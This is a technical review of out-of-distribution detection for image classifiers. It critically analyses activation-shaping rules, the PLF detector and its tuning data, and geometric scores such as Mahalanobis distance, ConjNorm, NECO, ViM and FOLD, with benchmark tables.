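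For OptFS, the fall at large activations does not require any OOD distribution. The ID-only formula multiplies activations by a factor proportional to the average contribution of their interval. That contribution is roughly the number of activations in the interval times their size and their average weight. If the average weight is the same for all sizes, the shaped activation is

f(z) ∝ z² p₀(z)

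For the positive half of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.66, this rises until z is 0.93 and then falls, reaching 13% of its peak value by z = 2. Average weights vary with activation size in real networks, but the example shows that a rapid drop in the number of ID activations as z grows is enough to produce the shape.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower factors for large activations in a ResNet-50 to two opposing effects. Large activations tend to have larger weights in ID images than in OOD images, which makes them useful for detection. But OOD images have more large activations, which reduces the difference in total contribution. This explanation depends on the classifier head, which the information-theoretic loss does not include.

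VRA shows that the same shape can require different assumptions under different objectives. Its formula lowers small activations only if they are more common among OOD images than among ID images. If the ID distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.66 and the OOD distribution is Laplace with the same mean, lowering small activations requires a Laplace scale below about 0.83. With the scale of 1 that Mondal and colleagues use, VRA's formula slightly raises small activations, whereas their loss sets them to zero. For VRA, Xu and colleagues relied on histograms of real activations rather than an assumed Laplace distribution.

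Researchers designed or tuned these rules for the energy score or the largest logit, so the rules may reflect how the head weights activations as much as how the activations are distributed. The theory of Mondal and colleagues shows that similar shapes can arise without assuming a score, but it does not show that the existing rules got their shapes this way. The link to ASH is weaker still, because ASH, unlike the derived curves, is not element-wise.

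### What real activations look like

Mondal and colleagues also plotted the activations of four ImageNet networks. The table gives their descriptions, together with the average AUROC that Zhao and colleagues report for three rules with the energy score:

| Network | ID activations | OOD activations | ReAct | OptFS | VRA-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | Laplace | 86.5% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
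| ViT-B/16 | Gaussian | Gaussian, different variance | 76.9% | 82.7% | 35.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Laplace | Laplace | 85.4% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | Gaussian, many zeros | Gaussian, many zeros | 81.1% | 82.9% | 16.7% |

For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the descriptions refer to the positive half of each distribution. These two networks fit the assumed families, but MobileNet-V2 and ViT-L/16 do not. ViT-B/16 fits only loosely, because its ID and OOD activations differ in variance, while the derived Gaussian curve assumes equal variances and different means.

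ResNet-50 also fits the Laplace case better than the Gaussian one. Its activations are never negative, but the Gaussian case assumes that only 16% of ID activations are positive. The part of the Gaussian curve that resembles ReAct and OptFS therefore applies to only a small minority of the assumed ID activations.

Some of the results agree with the proposed reading of the rules. VRA-P does better than ReAct on ResNet-50, where OOD activations look Laplace, and much worse on ViT-B/16, where they look Gaussian. But VRA-P sets all negative activations to zero, which is a simpler explanation for its failure on transformers. OptFS also does as well as VRA-P on ResNet-50, even though it supposedly assumes Gaussian OOD features.

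Mondal and colleagues report that their shaping function still performs well on the two networks that don't fit their assumptions. This is useful in practice, but it makes the function's success on the other two networks weaker evidence that the assumptions matter.

### Noisier pictures and stronger compression

Mondal and colleagues propose that detecting noisier OOD data requires clipping, which may come from strong compression. To test this on a ResNet-50, they added Gaussian noise to ImageNet validation images and treated each noisy set as OOD data. They used five noise levels, with standard deviations of 25, 50, 100, 150 and 255, presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. With more noise, the activations became more concentrated at small values but also had larger spikes, much like the peaks that motivated ReAct.

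They modeled the OOD activations with a Laplace distribution. For each noise level, they tuned a shaping function and estimated its information bottleneck value, I(Z; Z̃) − βI(Z̃; Y). The value fell as the noise increased, and an inverse Gaussian distribution gave similar results. They concluded that noisier OOD data need stronger compression.

For a fixed pair of distributions, a larger α lowers the bottleneck value at the optimum. In this experiment, however, the OOD distribution changes with the noise level. Noisier pictures are probably easier to distinguish from clean ones, which increases I(Z̃; Y) and lowers the bottleneck value even if I(Z; Z̃) stays the same. Estimating the two terms separately would show how much of the decrease in the bottleneck value comes from compression.

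The estimate of I(Z; Z̃) also depends on the assumed spread or on how one groups the activations. Adding noise to a picture does not change its class, so the result may not hold for pictures of unfamiliar classes.

### Whether the OOD distribution can be left out

Mondal and colleagues argue that the best shape depends on the OOD distribution. If so, it is surprising that OptFS loses so little performance without its OOD term. In the ResNet-50 check, performance fell substantially on only one of the eight datasets, ImageNet-O.

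Zhao and colleagues also tested eight networks, including transformers, using images of random noise in place of OOD data. Average AUROC was 83.0% with Gaussian noise and 82.8% with uniform noise, compared with 83.2% using ID data alone. The largest difference on any one network was 1.6 points. These substitutes are therefore not worth using, but the right OOD data might still help.

The ID-only version of OptFS drops the term but still implicitly assumes that OOD images have the same profile of contributions as ID images, only weaker. This assumption was close enough to the truth on most of the datasets tested, but that doesn't show whether the OOD activations are Gaussian.

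The evidence from Mondal and colleagues is mostly simulated curves. These show that the assumed distribution changes the solution, but they don't show how much the change matters for detection. In the equal-variance Gaussian case, for example, clipping at 0.5, clipping at 1 and not clipping produce visibly different shapes, but their AUROCs differ by less than 0.3 points.

VRA provides better evidence that OOD data can matter. Xu and colleagues built a version from histograms of 1% of the ID and OOD data, and it beat VRA-P on ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets. Its AUROC was 97.8% on CIFAR-10 (1.3 points higher than VRA-P) and 94.2% on CIFAR-100 (5.5 points higher). Some of this gain may come from the histogram-based function being more flexible than VRA-P's three-piece function, rather than from knowing the OOD distribution.

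Both claims could be right for the methods they concern. The OptFS solution changed little on most datasets, whereas VRA's formula uses the ratio p₁/p₀, which can vary by orders of magnitude in the tails. A more direct test would derive a curve from the information-theoretic loss for each of several OOD datasets, then evaluate each curve on all the other datasets. If AUROC barely changed, the choice of OOD distribution would matter much less in practice than the differences between the curves suggest.

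## Building the detector on a frozen network

Using a derived curve on a real network requires choosing its exact shape. Mondal and colleagues do this with PLF, a piecewise linear function that can approximate all the curves they derived. They fit its seven parameters to labelled ID and OOD images and leave the network's weights unchanged.

### The function and its parameters

PLF consists of three straight lines, with a possible jump between the first and the second:

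- y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)z/z₁ if 0 ≤ z < z₁
- y₂ + m₁(z − z₁) if z₁ ≤ z < z₂
- y₂ + m₁(z₂ − z₁) + m₂(z − z₂) if z ≥ z₂

The formula has breakpoints at z₁ and z₂. Its output starts at y₀, reaches y₁ just before the first breakpoint, and then jumps to y₂. The slope is m₁ between the breakpoints and m₂ after the second. The formula covers only non-negative activations, so a network that produces negative activations needs an additional rule.

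Several earlier shapes are special cases. The last row of the table gives the values that Mondal and colleagues fitted to a ResNet-50 in 2025.

| Shape | y₀ | y₁ | z₁ | y₂ | m₁ | z₂ | m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRA-P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReAct | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| No shaping | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fitted to ResNet-50 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

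The function in the first row sets activations below 0.5 to zero, leaves those between 0.5 and 2 unchanged, and is constant above 2. Raising y₁ to 0.5 removes the jump at 0.5 and leaves only ReAct's clipping. The fitted curve sets activations below 0.52 to zero and hardly changes an activation of 1. It turns 2 into 0.90 and 4 into 0.30, and its output becomes negative above about 5.

Some element-wise rules are outside the family because PLF cannot jump at its second breakpoint. VRA+ drops there, and OptFS can jump between any two of its intervals. Rules such as ASH and RAS are also outside the family because they use the whole feature.

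### Why the breakpoints are quantiles

Activations differ in size from one network to another. In the 2025 fits, the first breakpoint was 0.52 for ResNet-50 but 0.05 for ViT-B/16, so a range of values that suits one network may be useless for the other. In 2026, Mondal and colleagues instead searched over quantiles of the size of ID activations. If z₁ is at the 60th percentile, 60% of ID activations lie below it in any network, and doubling every activation doubles z₁ automatically. They used these search ranges:

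| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Quantile of z₁ | 0.15 to 0.85 |
| Quantile of z₂ | At least 0.10 above that of z₁, and at most 0.99 |
| y₀ and y₂ | −2 to 2 |
| Jump, y₂ − y₁ | 0 to 5 |
| m₁ | 0 to 2 |
| m₂ | −3 to 3 |

Only the breakpoints adapt to the network, because the heights y₀, y₁ and y₂ are in absolute units. If a network's activations were so large that z₁ was 5, leaving the middle activations unchanged would require y₂ = 5. That is outside the permitted range, so the search could not find VRA-P or ReAct.

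### Fitting and using the curve

The offline stage happens once, before the detector is in use:

1. Run the ID and OOD tuning images through the network and store their features.
2. Propose values for the seven parameters.
3. Apply the resulting curve to every stored activation, pass the shaped features through the frozen head, and compute the energy scores.
4. Calculate the AUROC between the ID and OOD tuning images.
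5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the parameters with the highest AUROC.
6. Set the threshold, for example at the value that 95% of ID tuning images exceed.

Most of the computation is in step 1. A ResNet-50 needs roughly 4 billion multiplications per image, or about 27 trillion for the 6,763 tuning images of the ImageNet-1K benchmark. Passing all the images' features through the head takes about 14 billion, so repeating this 100 times adds only 5%.

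At inference, the detector applies the fitted curve to each new image's feature, passes the result through the head, and compares the energy score with the threshold. Keeping the original logits for the predicted class requires running the head twice, and the second run adds about 2 million multiplications, or 0.05% of the network's total. Mondal and colleagues report that shaping takes on the order of microseconds per image on an A100 GPU, comparable to ReAct and VRA.

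### When both distributions are known

Someone who knows which families the ID and OOD activations follow, such as Gaussian and Laplace, can use a more direct method. They pool the activations of the validation images, estimate the parameters of each distribution, and run the descent algorithm described earlier. The resulting mean μ(z) replaces PLF, and the online stage stays the same.

This route still needs OOD images to estimate the OOD distribution, and it needs values for α and β. The loss also doesn't determine the scale and offset of μ, both of which affect the energy score. PLF avoids these problems because its tuning includes the head and the energy score.

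The direct route would still be a better test of the theory. With Gaussian and Laplace distributions, it requires estimating only four numbers from the images, and these are chosen to describe the activations rather than to maximise AUROC. But Mondal and colleagues report benchmark results only for PLF.

### How much of the detector is derived

The theory suggests the general form of PLF, which has three pieces, no downward jump, and a middle piece that never decreases. The data determine everything else, including whether the function has a jump and whether it rises, flattens or falls at large activations. The tuning does not use the KL divergence, the information bottleneck or the assumed distributions.

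The tuning is mostly random search. Mondal and colleagues evaluate 100 parameter settings and choose the first 80 at random. They choose the other 20 with the help of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the AUROC of untried settings. One hundred settings are few for seven parameters, since dividing each range in half gives 128 combinations, but random search works well if good settings are common. If 5% of the permitted settings are good, 80 random draws will include at least one of them 98% of the time. The theory could therefore help by defining a family in which good settings are common.

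The curves fitted in 2025 partly agree with the theory. For all four ImageNet networks, the output is zero or near zero for the smallest activations, then jumps, rises and falls. This shape resembles the curves derived from heavy-tailed OOD distributions with weak compression. But on the two transformers, the first piece ends at 0.05 or 0.06, so it covers a very small range of activations. On ViT-B/16, an activation of 0.04 becomes zero and one of 0.06 becomes 1.6, which is hard to explain as removing uninformative detail.

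The falling tails are also a little surprising, because Mondal and colleagues tuned these four curves on images of pure noise, and they associate noisy OOD data with strong compression and therefore with flat tails.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the last pieces of the fits for MLP-Mixer, a network built from fully connected layers, have slopes of 1.76 and 2.0. These slopes magnify differences between large activations, which none of the derived curves does. The fit can therefore produce shapes that the theory does not support, so the detector's results on these networks provide little evidence about the theory.

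### The validation-data objection

The tuning requires labelled OOD images, but in practice the OOD data are usually unknown. On most of the benchmarks, the tuning images also came from a dataset that supplied test images:

| Benchmark | ID tuning images | OOD tuning images | OOD test data from the same dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD, ImageNet-1K | 5,000 held-out images | 1,763 from OpenImage-O | Yes, other images |
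| OpenOOD, ImageNet-200 | 1,000 held-out images | The same 1,763 | Yes, other images |
| OpenOOD, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 1,000 held-out images | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet | Yes, other classes |
| Earlier benchmark, ImageNet-1K | ImageNet validation images | Gaussian noise | No |
| Earlier benchmark, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | CIFAR test images | Random subset of iSUN | Yes |

Zhao and colleagues used the earlier benchmark for OptFS. Its CIFAR results are the most open to criticism, because the ID tuning images came from the test split and because iSUN, a set of scene photographs, was one of the eight OOD test datasets. The noise images used for ImageNet avoid this problem. On OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues also require the tuning and test OOD images to come from different categories.

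As described earlier, the detector may adapt to the dataset its tuning images came from. This is probably a greater risk than memorising individual images, since seven numbers cannot store much about thousands of pictures.

An experiment with radio transmitters shows how badly this can go. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* trained a network to recognise three base stations from their signals and treated a fourth as OOD. Recordings of each station came from two days. The experiment tuned three element-wise functions on the fourth station's recordings from one day and tested them on those from the other. It also tuned them without any recordings of that station, by a method explained below. The table gives AUROC in percent:

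| Test data | Tuning data | ReAct (1 parameter) | VRA+ (3 parameters) | PLF (7 parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | OOD recordings from day 2 | 87.6 | 86.6 | 45.0 |
| Day 1 | Training classes only | 93.1 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| Day 2 | OOD recordings from day 1 | 53.4 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| Day 2 | Training classes only | 49.7 | 69.6 | 75.8 |

When tuned on day 2 and tested on day 1, PLF did worse than guessing, although the OOD signals came from the same transmitter on both days. The two simpler functions, tuned on the same recordings, still reached about 87%. The paper attributes PLF's failure to overfitting, since it has more parameters. When tuned on day 1 and tested on day 2, PLF did best of the three, so more parameters don't always hurt.

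The source of the tuning data seems to matter much more than the amount. When PLF was tuned on a random 0.1% of the fourth station's recordings from both days, about 60 recordings, its AUROC was 89.6%. Using 30% raised it only to 93.5%. These results come from one small dataset with a single OOD transmitter, so the size of the effect may not carry over to images.

### Tuning without OOD images

The "training classes only" rows use a method from *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026). The method trains several extra networks, each without some of the training classes, and treats the missing classes as OOD. It then chooses the parameters that work best on average across these networks and applies them to the original network. The radio experiment had six classes, one for each station and day, and each of the six extra networks was trained without two of them.

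Averaging over several sets of missing classes makes the parameters less dependent on any one set. But the missing classes come from the same source as the rest of the training data, so they mainly represent near-OOD inputs. The method assumes that a detector tuned on these classes will also detect far-OOD inputs.

The original network stays frozen, but training the extra networks requires the full training set and a lot of computation. Someone who has only downloaded a network may have neither.

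### The defence and the missing control

Mondal and colleagues can reply that rival methods tune on the same OpenOOD validation images, and that ReAct and VRA also used noise images. PLF therefore has no data that its rivals lack.

This addresses the objection that the data are unfair, but the methods still differ in how closely they can fit those data. PLF has seven parameters and ReAct has one, while the plain energy score, RAS and the ID-only version of OptFS need no tuning on OOD images. If PLF beats the others, the reason could be the theory behind its shape or just its extra parameters.

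The missing control is an equally flexible family of functions chosen without the theory. For example, one could place seven points at evenly spaced quantiles of the ID activations, let the height of each point vary freely, and join them with straight lines. This family also has seven parameters, but the curve can rise or fall between any two adjacent points. Tuning it on the same images with the same 100 evaluations would show whether PLF's form matters.

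The random part of the search allows a comparison that takes even less compute. If the theory picked out a useful family, random PLF settings should on average detect OOD images better than random settings of the other family, before any fitting. The search ranges would have to be comparable, since a family can look poor just because its ranges are too wide.

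## Features derived from the geometry of the whole vector

Element-wise shaping treats each activation separately, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose two activations of one class have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. They usually rise and fall together, so (1.5, −1.5) is an atypical feature vector, unlike (1.5, 1.5), even though each coordinate is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, within the range that covers 95% of ID values.

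A score that adds a function of the first activation to a function of the second cannot rank both typical features, (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), above both atypical features, (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). Both pairs have the values 1.5 and −1.5 in each position, so the scores of the two typical features add up to the same total as the scores of the two atypical ones. The sum of log-ratios that follows from the independence assumption is a score of this kind.

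### Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance of a feature from a class mean μ takes correlations into account through the covariance matrix Σ:

d(z, μ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = Σᵢ [uᵢᵀ(z − μ)]² / λᵢ

In the second form, uᵢ are the directions of the covariance's eigenvectors and λᵢ the variances along them. A deviation counts for more in a direction where ID features vary little. In the example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal on which the activations agree and 0.1 along the other:

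| Feature | Sum of squared coordinates | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 4.5 | 45 |

A threshold of 5.99 accepts 95% of this class, so the distance flags the second feature although each of its coordinates passes.

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis distance as an OOD detector in 2018. Their detector estimates a mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes, then scores an input by minus the squared distance to the nearest mean. If each class is normal with that shared covariance, this score is twice the log-density under the best-fitting class, up to a constant. It therefore has the weaknesses of any score based only on the ID density p₀. A 2021 variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, also fits a single normal distribution to all ID features and subtracts the squared distance under that distribution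 from the squared distance to the nearest class mean. This amounts to a likelihood ratio that uses the single broad distribution in place of the unknown OOD density p₁.

The Mahalanobis distance works much better on some networks than on others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein report an FPR95 on NINCO of 58% for a SwinV2 transformer and 31% for a less accurate ViT-B/16. They trace the difference to how well each network's features fit the normal distributions that the method assumes. In many dimensions, normally distributed features have almost constant length. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent standard normal activations has a length of about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. SwinV2's feature lengths varied much more than its fitted distributions implied, while the ViT's varied roughly as much as expected.

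SwinV2's classes also differed in variance, which makes a shared covariance too wide for the tight ones. If one class has variance 1 and an equally common class has variance 9, the shared variance is 5. A feature 4 units from the mean of the tight class should have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16. With the shared variance it gets 3.2, which is below the one-dimensional 95% threshold of 3.84, so the detector accepts it.

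Müller and Hein's fix is to scale features to equal length before estimating the means and covariance. This reduced SwinV2's FPR95 on NINCO from 58% to 31%, and the average across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets from 42.5% to 34.9%. It also corrected failures on simple artificial images, such as plain black ones, which tend to produce short features. With one ViT, the original distance failed 14 of 17 tests on such images, while the normalised distance failed none.

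Normalisation made detection worse for three networks. Two were ViTs whose feature lengths already needed little correction. The third was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

### Predicting when the distance works

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, 2026) looked for properties of ID features that predict how well the Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs. One is the local intrinsic dimension, m, an estimate of the number of directions in which features vary around a typical point, based on the distances to its 50 nearest neighbours. Another is the slope, s, of the logarithms of the within-class variances, ordered from largest to smallest. Networks with a lower m|s| tended to have a lower FPR95.

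The part of feature space that mattered for detection depended on the network. For a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, the best detection came mainly from the directions with the least variance. Some other networks needed only a few high-variance directions. This may help explain why Li and colleagues could improve detection by replacing the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which removes the extra weight on low-variance directions.

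Janiak and colleagues also turn normalisation into a matter of degree:

φ(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β = 0 leaves the feature unchanged, and β = 1 scales every feature to length one. The best value varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. β was chosen from ID data alone by computing m|s| for a range of values and picking the most pronounced turning point inside the range. Over 12 transformers, the average FPR95 was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β.

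The gain is small, and the rule is weakly justified. The turning point of the product m|s| is usually a maximum, so the rule often picks the β with the highest m|s|, even though low values go with good detection across networks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across networks does not necessarily identify the best β within one network.

### ConjNorm: a norm from an assumed density

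The energy score and the plain feature norm both reward length without limit. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConjNorm*, derive a different role for the norm from an assumed density:

1. Model each class k as a member of an exponential family, p(z|k) = exp(zᵀηₖ − ψ(ηₖ) − g(z)). Here ηₖ is a parameter vector and ψ, the cumulant function, makes the total probability one. Normal and gamma distributions both have this form.
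2. Rewrite the density as exp(−D(z, μₖ) − h(z)), where μₖ is the class mean. A known theorem guarantees that this is possible. D is the Bregman divergence, D(z, μ) = φ(z) − φ(μ) − (z − μ)ᵀ∇φ(μ), which measures how far φ at z lies above its tangent at μ. The function φ is the convex conjugate of ψ.
3. Choose ψ(η) = ½‖η‖_p², where ‖η‖_p = (Σ|ηᵢ|^p)^(1/p). Its conjugate is φ(z) = ½‖z‖_q², with 1/p + 1/q = 1.
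4. Substitute φ into D, which gives D(z, μ) = ½‖z‖_q² + ½‖μ‖_q² − zᵀ∇(½‖μ‖_q²).
5. Drop h(z), divide exp(−D) by a normalising constant for each class, and average over the classes to get the score.

With p = 2, D is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the assumed distribution is normal. For a class mean of (4, 1), the features (5, 1), (4, 2) and (4, 0) all have D = 0.5 when p = 2. When p = 3, their D values are 0.49, 0.54 and 0.72, so losing a weak activation that the class normally has increases D more than a change of the same size in the strong one.

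The role of length is easiest to see for a feature that points in the same direction as its class mean. If z = tμ, then

D(z, μ) = ½(t − 1)²‖μ‖_q²

The best length is that of the class mean, and a feature can be too long as well as too short.

The derivation has a serious gap. Peng and colleagues treat h(z) as a constant, but the theorem implies only that it does not depend on the class. It may differ between pictures, which would affect their ranking. For p = 2, the normal case, h(z) is constant. For other values of p, the assumed family does not exist when the feature has more than one activation. The second derivatives of a cumulant function are covariances, so they must exist at η = 0, and those of ½‖η‖_p² exist there only if p = 2. For other values of p, then, D is a reasonable measure of dissimilarity with one adjustable setting, but the exponential family does not justify it.

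The estimate of the normalising constant is also flawed. Peng and colleagues compute it from ID training features as if these were spread uniformly over feature space, and describe it as unbiased. The result is the average of exp(−D) over ID features, which differs from the normalising constant because ID features cluster.

ConjNorm can still work well. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, its average FPR95 was 28%, compared with 49% for GEM, the density score based on normal distributions. The best p was between 2 and 3. Replacing the conjugate q with 2 raised FPR95 by almost 10 points, so the pairing of norms seems to matter. On ImageNet with MobileNet-V2, the paper's text reports an average FPR95 of 21.5%, but the results listed for the four datasets average 37.0%. On Places, one of the four, ConjNorm's FPR95 was 62%, compared with 52% for ReAct.

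ConjNorm also fails on the two correlated activations because its formula uses the whole vector but contains no covariance. Their class mean is zero, so D reduces to ½‖z‖_q², which is the same for (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) for every p.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It develops when training continues after the network already classifies every training picture correctly, and it has four parts:

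- Features of the same class converge to their class mean.
- Measured from the average of all features, the class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1).
- The head's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's centred mean.
- The predicted class becomes the one with the nearest mean.

Under complete collapse, the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, while the means of 1,000 classes are almost perpendicular to one another and span 999 dimensions. A ViT-B/16 has only 768 feature dimensions, so it cannot collapse completely on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes.

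Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, combine the first and third parts. If a feature converges to its class mean μ_c, and the centred mean is parallel to the weight vector w_c, then

z − μ_G → λw_c

where μ_G is the average feature and λ is a positive number. An ID feature should therefore point along the weights of its predicted class once the average has been subtracted. They measure this with an angle, because networks that stop training early give poor estimates of λ, and then add the feature norm:

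score = ‖w_c‖ cos(w_c, z − μ_G) + α‖z‖₁

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the pattern was useful well before training ended. By epoch 50, the score detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for the maximum softmax probability.

The angle follows from the theorem for training features, but the claim that OOD features point elsewhere is only a plausible hypothesis. The reason for adding the norm is weaker. Liu and Qin argue that ID features must lie far from the origin to form the symmetric arrangement, but the definition of that arrangement fixes only angles and equal lengths, so it could be any size. Its centre is the average feature, not the origin. Liu and Qin also acknowledge that the angle is less effective when ID features cluster weakly, as in an ImageNet ResNet-50, and they added the norm to compensate.

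### Inside and outside the ID subspace

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, add a fifth property that does concern OOD data. As training proceeds, the average OOD feature becomes perpendicular to every ID class mean. They observed this trend in a ResNet-18 and a ViT trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD data. If OOD features are perpendicular to the subspace that ID features occupy, projecting them onto it should leave almost nothing, which suggests the score

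NECO(z) = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖

where P projects onto the leading principal components of the ID features.

The property concerns an average, but a detector needs it to hold for individual pictures. Suppose the ID subspace is the horizontal axis and the OOD features are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their horizontal components cancel, so their average, (0, 1), is perpendicular to the axis, yet each feature scores 0.95 out of 1. Nonnegative activations cannot cancel this way, but then the average is exactly perpendicular only if OOD pictures activate none of the units that the ID classes use. The network that could not tell dogs from cats clearly does not meet this condition.

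*ViM* (2022) uses the part of the feature outside the ID subspace, called the residual. The method shifts the origin so that the head needs no bias, finds the principal subspace of the ID features, and removes the feature's projection onto it. It then turns the length of the residual r into the logit of an extra, virtual class:

ℓ₀ = α‖r‖

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives α as the average largest logit of ID pictures divided by their average residual length. The softmax probability of the virtual class then measures how likely a picture is to be OOD. Dividing through by the exponential of ℓ₀ shows that this probability equals 1/(1 + exp(S − α‖r‖)), where S is the energy score. In the convention used here, ViM therefore ranks pictures by

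S(x) − α‖r‖

For example, if the logits are 10, 2 and 1 and α is 5, a picture with a residual of length 2 has a virtual-class probability of 50%, and one with a residual of length 3 has 99%. The energy score alone would rate them equally. ViM can distinguish features that differ only in the null space of the head, as long as the difference changes the length of the residual.

These scores are closely related. The Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction, while ViM's residual ignores the leading directions and weights the others equally. NECO measures the residual as a share of the feature vector's length, though with a different origin. Doubling a feature vector therefore doubles ViM's residual but leaves NECO unchanged.

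Their common weakness is an OOD picture whose feature lies within the ID subspace. The SwinV2 network from *Mahalanobis++* illustrates this, with FPR95 in percent:

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 47.8 | 38.3 | 50.9 | 26.3 | 13.9 |
| NECO | 48.7 | 32.6 | 39.8 | 17.6 | 5.8 |
| ViM | 75.7 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 15.4 | 1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.4 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 23.2 | 3.5 |
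| Mahalanobis++ | 62.0 | 31.3 | 28.7 | 9.7 | 1.6 |

Adding the residual to the energy score greatly improves detection on the three far-OOD datasets but makes it much worse on the two near-OOD ones. NECO does well on this network, but its average FPR95 on a ResNet-50 was 77%. Closeness to ID features does not guarantee a better ranking, as Wang and Xiao also found.

### Local flatness

In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Park, Jung and colleagues start from the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the network's weights change. In the networks they measured, curvature was lowest on ID data and highest on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, the largest curvature in any direction was 2.2 times the ID value for near-OOD data and 7.4 times for far-OOD data.

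Computing this for every weight is expensive, so their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature of the energy score with respect to the feature. It adds up the curvature over all directions, which is the trace of the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear head, this simplifies to

trace = Σᵢ pᵢ‖wᵢ − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ

The trace is the variance of the class weight vectors under the softmax probabilities. It is near zero when the network is confident and large when the probability is split between classes with very different weights. FOLD treats low values as in-distribution. In this basic form, the trace depends on the image only through the softmax probabilities, so it measures uncertainty about the class and is unaffected by feature components in the null space.

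Their theorem considers two ID classes with normal distributions N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ). The OOD features have the same covariance, but the means are rotated by R and rescaled by c, giving N(cRμ, Σ) and N(−cRμ, Σ). The expected trace is at least as large for OOD data as for ID data if

c|μᵀΣ⁻¹Rμ| ≤ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

In the proof, the trained classifier's weight vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, and the trace is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks when the logit is zero. The logit has the same spread for ID and OOD data, so the group whose average logit is closer to zero has the higher expected trace. The condition holds exactly when the average OOD logit is no further from zero than the average ID logit.

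Take Σ as the identity matrix and μ with length 2, and set the weight vector equal to μ, as the proof does:

| Features | Average logit for the class at μ | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 4 | 0.19 |
| OOD, rotated by 60° | 2 | 0.45 |
| OOD, stretched by c = 1.5 | 6 | 0.05 |

Rotation makes the network less confident, and FOLD works in that case. Stretching without rotation violates the condition and makes the OOD data look more in-distribution than the ID data. The theorem therefore assumes that the network is less confident on OOD pictures, which is the main thing one would want to prove.

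Park, Jung and colleagues say that their analysis offers intuition, not a formal guarantee, because it does not capture deep networks with many classes. It also leaves out a step that strongly affects the results. Before computing the trace, FOLD divides the feature by ‖z‖^α, since long features make the softmax so confident that the curvature vanishes. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| ID dataset | No normalisation | Partial | Full (α = 1) |
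|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 62.2 |

Full normalisation performs best on CIFAR-10 but very poorly on ImageNet-200. Park, Jung and colleagues attribute the drop to losing useful information about length. The head may also contribute, because it was trained on full-length features. Ignoring biases, shortening a feature from length 20 to 1 turns logits of 10, 2 and 1 into 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, which makes the softmax output much closer to uniform. *Mahalanobis++* avoids this problem by estimating its means and covariance from the normalised features.

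One way to choose α without OOD pictures is to remove the correct class's logit for each ID picture and treat the results as artificial OOD data. This worked as well as a manually set α on CIFAR-10, but lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 81.9% to 79.8%.

### What averaging discards

In most convolutional networks, each entry of z is the average of a grid of activations, one for each region of the image. The grids (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both average to 1, so no function of z can distinguish them, although their maxima are 1 and 4.

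The multiplier that Hassan and colleagues apply to the energy score in Catalyst comes from these grids:

γ = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, c)

where fᵢ is the mean, standard deviation or maximum over the grid of unit i, and c is the clipping threshold. The mean is a useful control because it is the ordinary feature. When activations are never negative, γ is then the L1 norm of the feature after ReAct's clipping, and contains nothing that averaging discarded. The table shows average FPR95 in percent:

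| ID dataset and network | Energy score | With mean | With standard deviation | With maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 35.5 | 24.9 | 17.7 | 16.6 |
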